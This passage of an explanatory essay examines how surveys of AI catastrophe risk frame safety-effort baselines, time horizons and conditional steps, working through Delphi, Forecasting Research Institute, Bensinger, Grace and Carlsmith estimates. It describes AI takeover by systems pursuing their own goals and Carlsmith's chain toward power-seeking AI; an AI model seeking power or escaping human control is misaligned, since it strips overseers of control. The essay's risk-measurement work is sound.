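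| What the respondent should suppose | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the named safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards include companies keeping the weights of their most advanced AI models private, so that outsiders cannot download and modify them. Companies also protect these models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Major economies also require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

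The safeguards cut the estimate by about two-thirds, a larger proportion than for any risk in the table from the Delphi study. They also removed nearly nine-tenths of the increase from the new AI capability. The estimate fell by less than 1 percentage point, compared with 9 or 10 points for some of the Delphi risks, because the epidemic was so unlikely to begin with. Comparisons of the two studies should therefore use ratios as well as percentage points.

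Although the institute calls 0.3% the "baseline" risk, it is an all-things-considered estimate, which includes whatever AI progress and safeguards the expert expected by 2028. The 1.25% also leaves safeguards open. An expert who thought governments and companies might adopt the package anyway had already lowered the 1.25% to allow for that. Suppose she saw a 20% chance that they would. Her risk without the package, *r*, would then satisfy

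0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × *r* = 1.25%

which makes *r* about 1.46%. The package would be worth 1.06 points to her, rather than the 0.85 points that come from subtracting 0.4% from 1.25%. To measure the full effect, the question would have to specify the absence of the safeguards as carefully as their presence.

The experts' overall estimate of 0.3% also rested on a forecast of AI progress that proved wrong. Their estimate was 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most respondents expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. An expert who still stood by the 1.5% should therefore have raised the overall estimate. The conditional estimates can change too, as people learn how much a test score matters in practice. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a later study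 by the institute, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory-skills trial.

### Removing one group's work

The older *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked about a smaller change in effort. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, overlapping communities that supplied much of the early interest in the subject.

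One of the organizers later reported that removing this work raised the median estimate from 10% to 25% and the mean from 23% to 32%. The median can rise more than the mean because it depends only on the middle of the range of answers. For example, if three respondents' estimates rose from 5% to 15%, from 10% to 25% and from 54% to 56%, their medians and means would match the survey's. The median would rise by 15 points, although the estimates rose by only 9 points on average. If everyone answers both questions, the change in the mean always equals the average change per person, but the change in the median may not.

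The question included an instruction to change nothing else about the world, including beliefs about how important and tractable AI risk is, so respondents were not meant to treat the lack of work as evidence of how hard the problem is. The Delphi scenarios contained no such instruction. However, many of the 2020 respondents worked at organizations in the communities whose work the question removed from the scenario. People who choose a career in AI safety presumably think the work helps, so outsiders might have reported a smaller effect.

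### An audience that heard "largely unimpeded"

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who attended a lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares took the question about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the lecture, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, which the paper reports as 50%. The AI researchers, who were not given that instruction, had a median answer of 5%.

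The tenfold difference in estimates may not come entirely from the assumption of no intervention, because the surveys also differed in who answered, when, and in what format. The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a lecture based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who attend such a lecture are likely to be more worried about AI than most. They answered more than two years after the researchers, and AI had improved a great deal in between. They also chose from seven ranges, four of which lay above 40%, while the researchers could type in any number. Kestin and Soares list all these differences and say only that the added instruction may have pushed the estimates upward.

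In the studies that asked the same people about different levels of safety effort, estimates changed by a factor of about 1.4 (for the mean in the 2020 survey) to about 3 (for the biological safeguards). As a rough check, multiplying the AI researchers' 5% by these factors gives 7% to 15%. The assumption of no outside intervention could have a larger effect than any of the changes in those studies, but it would have to raise the 5% tenfold to explain the 50% estimate by itself.

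The Harvard instruction rules out most outside intervention, such as new laws, but still lets companies do their own safety work, so it is closer to Christiano's "no policy effort" than to his "no effort". A respondent who trusts AI companies to police themselves could reasonably ignore the instruction, but one who expects most of the reduction in risk to come from regulation should raise their estimate a lot.

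The audience answered the same question again after the lecture and discussion. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% and the median rose to the 60–80% range, although the baseline had not changed. Social pressure may explain part of the rise, since the audience had just heard an hour of argument and discussion about whether AI would kill everyone. Kestin and Soares could have measured the effect of "largely unimpeded" by leaving the instruction out for a random half of the audience.

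### A question with a huge effort inside it

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 responded. Both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. One attributed the loss to "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the other to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% for the research question and 30% for the deployment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

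The research question has an implicit baseline, because to blame a catastrophe on too little research, a respondent has to imagine what enough research would have achieved. In the notes, Bensinger suggested imagining a world as similar to ours as possible, except that ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, work on technical safety for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrives. A catastrophe counts only if it happens in our world and would not have happened in that one. If the total risk is 40% in our world and 10% in the imagined one, and research never makes things worse, the right answer is 30%. A low answer can therefore mean either that AI is safe or that no amount of research would help.

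Bensinger explained in another note that he asked both questions in case the answers differed greatly. Someone could give a lower probability for the research question because they thought AI might not do what its makers intended even after a major research effort. Respondents gave other reasons in their comments. One, who answered 26% and 66%, feared that people might solve the technical problem but apply the solution badly, or that safe systems might lose out to more capable ones.

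Respondents also interpreted the research question differently. One answered 15%, taking "research" to mean work that the researchers finish and hand over as a blueprint to whoever builds AGI. Including the work of building AGI carefully would have doubled the answer to about 30%, the same as that person's answer to the other question, without any change in their views about AI. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, where readers guessed the results in advance, one reader changed their own answer to 4% after reading the note about ten thousand researchers. The reader found the question odd because they thought such a team would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical and turn to politics and moral philosophy.

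People may be unable to use a baseline even when it is specified in detail. The biological study described safeguards that governments and companies could adopt within a few years, but Bensinger's respondents had to imagine a civilization that puts enormous effort into AI safety and is otherwise like ours. One of them objected that a world so devoted to technical safety would surely also put far more effort into governance and ethics.

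### What each design can measure

Comparing separate surveys is the weakest way to measure the effect of a baseline, and the surveys from 2020 and 2021 show how misleading it can be. The 2020 survey counted every kind of existential catastrophe due to AI, including war and deliberate misuse, while Bensinger's 2021 deployment question covered only AI systems that fail to do what their users intend. The broader question should have received the higher probability, but its median was 10%, compared with 30% for the narrower one.

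The likely explanation is that the two surveys had different respondents and collected answers differently. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, and their mean answer was 80%. MIRI's share in the 2020 survey was about 2%. But even without MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's median was 26%. The answer format may have mattered too. The 2020 survey offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could suggest to respondents that low answers were normal. Bensinger let people write any number. If these differences can reverse the expected order of two estimates, they can easily hide the effect of a baseline or be mistaken for it.

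Asking the same people under two baselines removes the differences between people. Someone who is gloomy about everything gives high answers to both questions, and the gloom mostly cancels when a researcher subtracts one from the other. This design is the best way to learn how much difference the respondents think safety effort makes. It is also cheap. Suppose answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25 percentage points, and that a person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8. With 50 people, the standard error of the average gap, which measures how far it might be off by chance, is

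25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) / √50 ≈ 2.2 points.

Random assignment gives each person one version of the question, chosen by chance, so apart from the wording, the groups differ only by luck. Under the same assumptions, getting the standard error down to 2.2 points takes about 250 people in each group, or 500 in total, compared with 50 when each person answers both versions. This is why researchers who need scarce experts prefer to ask the same people twice.

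Random assignment needs more people than asking each person both questions, but it is the better way to measure how an unstated baseline distorts answers. The gap between one person's paired answers doesn't show how people respond when the baseline is left blank. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign people to one of three versions of the question: one with no stated baseline, one that assumes no added safety effort, and one that asks for an all-things-considered estimate. Suppose the mean answers were 13%, 20% and 10%, respectively. If people's readings of the question were unrelated to their beliefs about the risk, the 13% would suggest that about three in ten had read the blank version as assuming no added effort. The Delphi study, the 2020 survey and the Harvard survey did not use random assignment to vary the baseline.

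### Whether asking both questions exaggerates the gap

Someone who answers under Business as Usual and is then asked about Pragmatic Mitigations can tell that the researcher is interested in the difference. Giving the same number twice might look careless, or like a claim that policy is useless, so the respondent may lower the second answer without thinking much about the size of the reduction.

The Delphi results are consistent with this habit. On a scale from 1 to 5, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 for each of the 24 risks, which include pornography, job losses and AI-designed weapons. It would be surprising if pragmatic policy worked almost equally well against such different risks. But the experts may actually have expected policy to help modestly with every risk, and the chance of catastrophe fell by quite different amounts across the risks. Feedback could also have strengthened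 a shared habit, because in the third round the experts saw one another's severity ratings and a joint summary of comments on both scenarios.

People who see two questions together don't always give different answers. Some of Bensinger's respondents gave the same answer to both, such as 20% and 20% or 50% and 50%, and a few gave a higher number for the research question even though his note had explained why it might be lower. The pressure to give different answers was probably weaker in his survey, since neither question was obviously the optimistic one.

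Asking for both answers can also make the gap too small. A person who has just written 20% may anchor on that number and adjust too little, even for a drastic change in policy. In the Delphi study, the survey form also filled in each expert's earlier answers at the start of a new round, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

A survey could test whether seeing both scenarios exaggerates the difference between people's answers by randomizing which scenario comes first. People give their first answer before seeing the other scenario, so comparing first answers between the two groups is an ordinary randomized comparison. If those answers differ by 5 points on average, but each person's own two answers differ by 10, seeing both scenarios has doubled the gap.

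The 5-point difference would better indicate how much a change of wording moves the results of an ordinary survey, but it would not necessarily be the true value of safety effort. People who see only one scenario may skim over the assumption and answer as they would have anyway, while seeing both may make them take it seriously. The 10-point difference could therefore still be closer to what respondents believe about policy, especially if they can explain which measures would produce the reduction.

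## Setting the time horizon

The studies that varied safety effort also asked about very different time periods. Experts in the Delphi study looked about five years ahead, forecasters in the biological study considered the single year 2028, and the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed was given no time limit. How much a longer horizon raises a person's probability depends on when they expect the danger to come.

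### Four kinds of horizon

A question about risk "by 2070" covers 49 years for someone answering in 2021 but only 44 for someone answering in 2026. A respondent who thinks every year is equally risky should therefore lower their answer a little each year that passes without a catastrophe. A fixed end date can also make a delay look like a reduction in risk. If a treaty pushed the arrival of dangerous AI from 2065 to 2075 and changed nothing else, the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 would fall almost to zero, even though the AI would be just as dangerous when it arrived.

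A rolling period such as "within the next 100 years" has a fixed length, but its end date depends on when the question is asked. It suits a survey that researchers repeat every year, since each wave covers an equally long future. It is less suitable for quotation, because readers may not know when the remark was made. Infobae dates Christiano's warning about the next three years to November 9, 2026, so the period he meant ends in November 2029. Someone who sees the remark in an undated clip in 2028 will place the end of that period about two years too late.

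A horizon can also start from a milestone, as in "within ten years of powerful AI". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which used this form to ask what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress two years after HLMI and an 80% chance thirty years after it. People who disagree about when HLMI will arrive can still compare their answers to such a question.

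A deadline counted from a milestone is vague if the milestone is poorly defined. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives only a 50% chance that such AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of its arrival. "Ten years after AGI" could therefore end a decade earlier for a respondent who counts from when the AI exists than for one who counts from when it has taken over the work.

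The last option is to set no time limit, as in "Will AI ever cause an existential catastrophe?" This covers everything a worried person might care about, but nobody can ever settle the question with a no. Answering it also requires a view about the very distant future. If the same small risk recurred every year forever, the total probability would approach 100%, so anyone who gives a low answer must expect the danger to fade or something else to end humanity first.

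### Questions that contain two dates

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation that has since closed, offered $500,000 prizes for analysis that moved its estimates about AI far enough. One estimate was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential through loss of control of AGI, conditional on "AGI being developed by 2070". The deadline applies only to the development of AGI, not to the catastrophe. The estimate therefore covers a takeover in 2090 by an AGI built in 2068, but not a takeover in 2071 if AGI is first developed that year.

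A reader who skims the question may apply the 2070 deadline to both the development of AGI and the catastrophe. The Fund would have paid for an argument that moved its probability from 15% down to 7% or up to 35%. Suppose an essay persuaded the Fund that AGI developed by 2070 had a 36% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, with a third of that chance falling after 2070. The essay would win under the question as written. If the catastrophe also had to happen by 2070, the probability would be only 24% and the essay would not win.

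The same confusion can spoil a calculation of the overall risk. The Fund put the chance of AGI at 20% by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 39% by 2070, and

39% × 15% ≈ 5.8%

The 5.8% is the risk from AGI developed by 2070. It includes catastrophes that happen after that year, so it shouldn't be labeled the risk by 2070. It also isn't the total risk, because it leaves out AGI developed after 2070. If AGI were equally dangerous whenever it arrived, counting arrivals up to 2100 would raise the figure to 60% × 15%, or 9%.

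Open Philanthropy kept this structure in its 2023 successor contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes. The contest question also supposed AGI by 2070 and then asked about an existential catastrophe without setting a deadline for it. Leaving out the deadline prevents a respondent from answering "low" merely because a late AGI wouldn't have time to do any harm. A writer who wants an open-ended horizon should add "at any time afterwards".

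### Whether to date the loss of control or the harm

An AI catastrophe may take years, so a question with a deadline has to specify which moment counts. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover. If AI systems took control in October 2029 and most of the deaths came in 2031, the takeover would fall within his three-year horizon, but most deaths would not.

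The lag between loss of control and mass deaths matters most for short horizons. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance of a permanent loss of control in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, or 20% in total, and expects mass deaths to follow four years later. They should then give an 8% chance of loss of control by the end of 2030, but a 0% chance of mass deaths by that date. By the end of 2040, both probabilities are 20%.

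The Forecasting Research Institute has dated some catastrophes by when they begin and others by when the deaths occur. In a 2023 study, it counted extinction, or a collapse that leaves humanity with a tiny economy or population for at least a million years, "beginning before 2100". Nobody could confirm such a collapse for a million years, but respondents knew to count one that started in 2099. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey question that counted a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period.

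Loss of control may also be hard to date because people might not notice it when it happens. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 survey of shortening forecasts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks people who talk about timelines to specify "Time Until What?" He considers it unlikely but realistically possible that in 2027 humanity will pass the point of no return or in effect lose control of the future. He says the same of serious disruption to daily life. Either could happen that year without the other, so an estimate for one is a poor substitute for an estimate for the other.

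### Converting an estimate from one horizon to another

A reader who has one estimate for 2070 and another for 2100 may want to put them on the same horizon. The simplest method assumes that the hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens if it hasn't happened yet, stays constant. If the rate is *r*, then the chance of getting through *T* years safely shrinks exponentially, like savings that lose a fixed share of their value every year. The probability that the event happens within *T* years is

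P(T) = 1 − exp(−rT)

and a person's rate follows from any one of their estimates:

r = −ln(1 − P) / T

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 5% by 2070. Spread evenly over 49 years, that is

r = −ln(0.95) / 49 ≈ 0.00105

or about 0.1% a year. Over the 79 years to 2100, the formula gives 8%, and over 1,000 years it gives 65%. Simply scaling 5% up in proportion to the number of years would give 102% for 1,000 years, which is why the formula uses the chance of survival instead.

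A constant rate suits asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one century as in the next. The danger from AI may instead come only in the few years around the arrival of very capable AI, when people either keep control of it or lose it for good. In that case, if such AI is certain to arrive before 2070, someone who puts the risk by 2070 at 5% should also put the risk for all time at 5%. If it has only a 65% chance of arriving by then but will certainly arrive eventually, the risk given arrival is 5% / 65%, or 7.7%, which is also the risk for all time.

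| When the risk falls | By 2070 | By 2100 | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over every year | 5% | 8% | 65% |
| Around AI's arrival, which is certain by 2070 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Around AI's arrival, with a 65% chance by 2070, 85% by 2100 and certainty within 1,000 years | 5% | 6.5% | 7.7% |

The estimates for 2100 are fairly close together, so converting from 2070 to 2100 introduces little error under any of these assumptions. Over 1,000 years, the highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, and the 5% figure can't settle which row is right. Someone who expects each generation to build new AI systems that could escape control has a reason to use something like the first row. Someone who thinks a safe first generation of AI systems would protect humanity from later ones should use the second or third.

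Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez found a similar spread with three more elaborate models of how likely civilization is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse from any cause within 1,000 years. The models differ in how the hazard changes over time. One is a "time of perils" model, in which the risk is high now and falls if humanity gets through the dangerous period. Another makes the hazard depend on how technological capability and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez fitted the models to people's forecasts of extinction by 2100, and the resulting median probabilities for 1,000 years ranged from about 1% to about 49%, a wider range than the uncertainty within any single model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes in the preprint that a single long-range figure mainly reflects the modeller's assumptions about the hazard, and the arithmetic above supports that.

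A better way to learn how the hazard changes over time is to ask respondents for estimates at several dates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for such estimates of the probability that more than 10% of people die within a five-year period. The experts answered for a scenario in which AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and for one in which rapid progress lets AI match or surpass the best humans.

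| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, these medians imply a hazard of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that for the rest of the century. Extending the pre-2030 rate to 2100 would have given 15%, but the experts' answer was 10%. In the slow scenario, the implied hazard more than doubles after 2030, from about 0.02% to 0.05% a year, and falls back after 2050. The median at each date may belong to a different expert, so perhaps nobody on the panel holds exactly these views. But the medians suggest that experts don't think the annual risk is constant.

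### Two groups over a thousand years

The most striking effect of a change of horizon comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. The worried participants were experts on the subject, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

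Discussion barely narrowed the gap between the skeptics' and the worried group's probability estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups were much closer on a question that covered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, with medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group.

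| Question | Skeptics | Worried group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | About 170 |
| Broader set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | About 1.3 |

A longer horizon alone can't explain why the skeptics' estimate rises from 0.12% to 30% if they think the yearly risk is constant. A probability of 0.12% over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 implies only about 1.5% over 1,000 years, a twentieth of their estimate. They must expect the yearly risk to be higher after 2100, or consider the broader set of outcomes much more likely, or both.

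The broader set included extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in the human population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. A century of widespread misery would count in this set, while the question about 2100 required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

The event and the horizon changed together, so comparing the two medians cannot show how much each change contributed. Either the broader event or the longer horizon could account for the gap. If the skeptics' 30% were all existential catastrophe, the yearly risk after 2100 would have to be about 25 times the yearly risk before it. If the 30% were instead spread evenly over the 1,000 years, the chance of some bad outcome by 2100 would be 2.7%, and existential catastrophe could make up at most about a twentieth of that. Isolating the effect of time would require estimates for the same event at both dates.

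There is good evidence that timing explains part of the disagreement between people worried about AI risk and skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. One skeptic wrote that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected that AGI and superintelligence would take longer to arrive, that a superintelligence would need time to become misaligned, and that killing every human would then take a long time.

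Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Some skeptics thought such AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. The skeptics expected a long gap between powerful AI and AI that replaces humanity as the driving force, which the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study lists as a question for further research. A question with a horizon of "ten years after powerful AI" would have excluded most of the danger the skeptics foresaw.

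The skeptics' answers also show that a question with a fixed end date can make a delay in the risk look like a reduction. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk by 2100 would drop from 0.1% to 0.05% if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, and that a slowdown would make them more confident that this would happen after 2100. Their estimate of the risk over 1,000 years might therefore hardly change.

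### Whether respondents notice the horizon

The calculations so far assume that people adjust their answers to the period in the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning AI researchers different wordings of a question about extinction or severe disempowerment. One group answered the version that Kestin and Soares later adapted, which has no time limit. Another group answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added.

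| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the limit, and the median was the same. The standard error of the difference in means is about 1.1 points, so a difference this large would occur by chance about 9 times in 100 even if the limit had no effect. The true effect on the mean could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a reduction of about 4 points.

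Researchers may have had a good reason to give similar answers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and someone who expects the danger soon after HLMI would place nearly all of it within a century. But the same survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance only by 2116 that machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who ties the danger to that event should expect much of it to come after the 100 years end in 2123, so the limit should have lowered their answer a lot.

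Other explanations also fit the result. People who saw no time limit may have assumed one, such as their grandchildren's lifetimes. Or they may have chosen a number to match how frightening AI seems and ignored the period. Asking a third group about a ten-year period would help distinguish these explanations. If that group's mean were also near 15%, respondents would probably be ignoring the time horizon, since few researchers in 2023 expected most of the danger within ten years.

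Changing the event in the question had a larger effect in the same survey. When the question attributed the catastrophe to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the mean was 19.4% and the median 10%. This event is narrower than a catastrophe caused by AI advances, which could also come from deliberate misuse, so its probability should be no higher. Because a few words raised the mean by 3 points when they should not have raised it at all, a 1.8-point fall in the expected direction is weak evidence that people thought carefully about time.

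The way a survey asks about dates also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for the probability of each milestone by then. The other half received fixed probabilities and named the years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the survey combined them with equal weight. A risk question with a deadline resembles the fixed-years format, so it may lead people to think advanced AI is further away than if they had to name a date.

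AI Impacts, which ran the survey, published a reanalysis of the 2023 data in December 2024 and answers to questions about its methods in October 2025. Its blog had no results from a later round of the survey at that point, so the 2023 comparison was still the group's latest published test of the 100-year limit.

Geopolitical forecasting provides clearer evidence that people neglect time horizons. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that forecasters would be insensitive to the length of time in a question, just as people are about as concerned when 2,000 migratory birds die as when 200,000 do. He thought forecasters would replace the hard question of how likely an event was within the period with the easier question of whether the arguments for or against it seemed stronger. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, tested this by asking randomly chosen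 groups how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within either the next three months or the next six.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at the three-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column assumes a constant hazard. If the regime has a 40% chance of falling in the first three months, it has a 60% chance of surviving them and a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of surviving six, which leaves a 64% chance of a fall within six months. A regular forecaster could defend 41% only by arguing that the regime would either fall almost at once or be safe for the following three months. The superforecasters came close to the constant-hazard figure, although none of them saw both versions of the question. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving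 Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers and colleagues, describes how the tournament organizers picked each year's top performers and put them in elite teams.

The Syrian case is extreme. In Mellers's other examples, regular forecasters did respond to the horizon, though less than they should have. Three months and six months are also easier to imagine than a century and a millennium, so the experiments can't show how much people neglect horizons in AI questions. They do give a reason to take short-range horizon effects more seriously when they come from superforecasters than when they come from AI researchers, who, as Grace and colleagues point out, are experts in AI, not forecasting.

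Surveys of the public have used such different questions that comparing them reveals little about how the time horizon affects answers. Members of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Harvard audience's median was in the 40% to 60% range, but the question was about a far worse event and had no time limit. A pollster could measure the effect of the horizon by randomly splitting one sample and giving both halves the same question, with "within the next 10 years" for one half and "within the next 100 years" for the other.

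### Where the horizon cuts through a person's expectations

Suppose that someone thinks a catastrophe would come soon after AGI or not at all. Moving the horizon from one date to another then adds

P(AGI arrives between the two dates) × P(catastrophe | AGI)

to their answer. The same ten years can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where they fall.

Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If AGI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived, the overall risk would be 5% by 2027, 10% by 2034 and 15% by 2045. Extending the horizon from 2027 to 2034 therefore doubles the risk, while removing the 2045 limit altogether adds at most 5 points. For the skeptics who expected AI to displace humans in 2450, the risk would differ little between 2034 and 2045 but a lot between 2400 and 2500.

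Two people who agree on the risk by one date can disagree on the risk by a later one. Mara and Tom, the hypothetical respondents, both gave 6% by 2050, but Mara thought AGI was likely by then and fairly safe, while Tom thought it unlikely and dangerous. Suppose that Mara gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and Tom gives it 80%, and that neither thinks the danger depends on when it arrives. Mara's risk by 2100 is then 95% × 10%, or 9.5%, and Tom's is 80% × 40%, or 32%. A survey limited to risk by 2050 would not have revealed this difference. Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups instead came closer together as the horizon grew, though the event in question also changed.

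Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also change, which can affect answers to a question with a fixed deadline. AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 a year later. A 2050 deadline therefore fell ten years before the 50% date in the first survey and three years after it in the second. Someone who followed that shift would have raised their estimate of the risk by 2050 without coming to believe that AI was more dangerous, and their estimate with no deadline need not have changed.

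A survey can show when experts expect a risk to fall by asking whether an event will happen and, if so, when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage a 62% chance by 2050. If it does happen, the median estimates were a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Half of the risk these experts see up to 2050 therefore falls in the first nine years or so, and a deadline within that period would strongly affect their answers.

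### Why three years now matters so much

Paul Christiano now expects powerful AI sooner than he did in 2023. The description of his 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives his timelines for powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026, the same interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarized Christiano's new view as a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows AI down (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The two milestones may not be identical, and the newer figure is conditional. Even so, a three-year horizon now covers a large share of the arrival dates Christiano has in mind, whereas in 2023 it would have ended before most of them.

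His all-things-considered estimates from September 2026 reflect this. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A constant 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years, so the annual risk must rise to about 6% in the second and third years to reach 15%. That fits his view in *personal statement on joining the openai board* that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years and could then speed up progress dramatically.

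Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070 averages about 0.1% a year. At Christiano's rate for the first year, the risk would reach 5% in about 15 months. An estimate for the next year or two can now be as high as an estimate for the next half century was in 2021. The comparison doesn't measure how far any one person has changed their mind, because the two estimated somewhat different events and Carlsmith didn't claim that the risk was spread evenly.

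In Toronto in November, Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He gave no percentage, and said that someone might call it 10%, 50% or 90%. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months, and thought that much of the risk lay beyond three years. The next evening, according to BetaKit, he gave the shorter period as six to 18 months. A listener who remembers only "three years" might wrongly conclude that he expected the danger to pass after that.

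Asking only about risk by 2070 or 2100 would now hide what people most need to know, which is how much of that risk falls in the next few years. Suppose two people each give a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2070, but one places 15 percentage points of it before the end of 2029 and the other places 1 point there. A survey with a 2070 deadline would record the same answer from both, though only the first has a strong reason to want emergency measures next year. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is not good if it assumes more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

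Short horizons also allow people to check a forecast sooner, although a few quiet years would prove less than they might seem to. Imagine that someone in late 2026 thinks a 15% estimate for the next three years and a 1% estimate are equally likely to be right. If no takeover happens, the first estimate gave that outcome a probability of 85% and the second gave it 99%. The chance that the first was right falls only from 50% to

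0.85 / (0.85 + 0.99) ≈ 46%

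## Stating which earlier events are assumed to have happened

Besides the arrival of AGI, a question can include the assumption that the AI is hard to control, or that it has already done serious damage.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known chain of such assumptions. It considers one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith calls the dangerous systems APS systems, after their three properties: advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion; agentic planning, meaning they make and carry out plans; and strategic awareness, meaning they understand what they would gain from power over people.

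Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of this and all earlier steps | Risk of catastrophe once this and all earlier steps are given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 8% |
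| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
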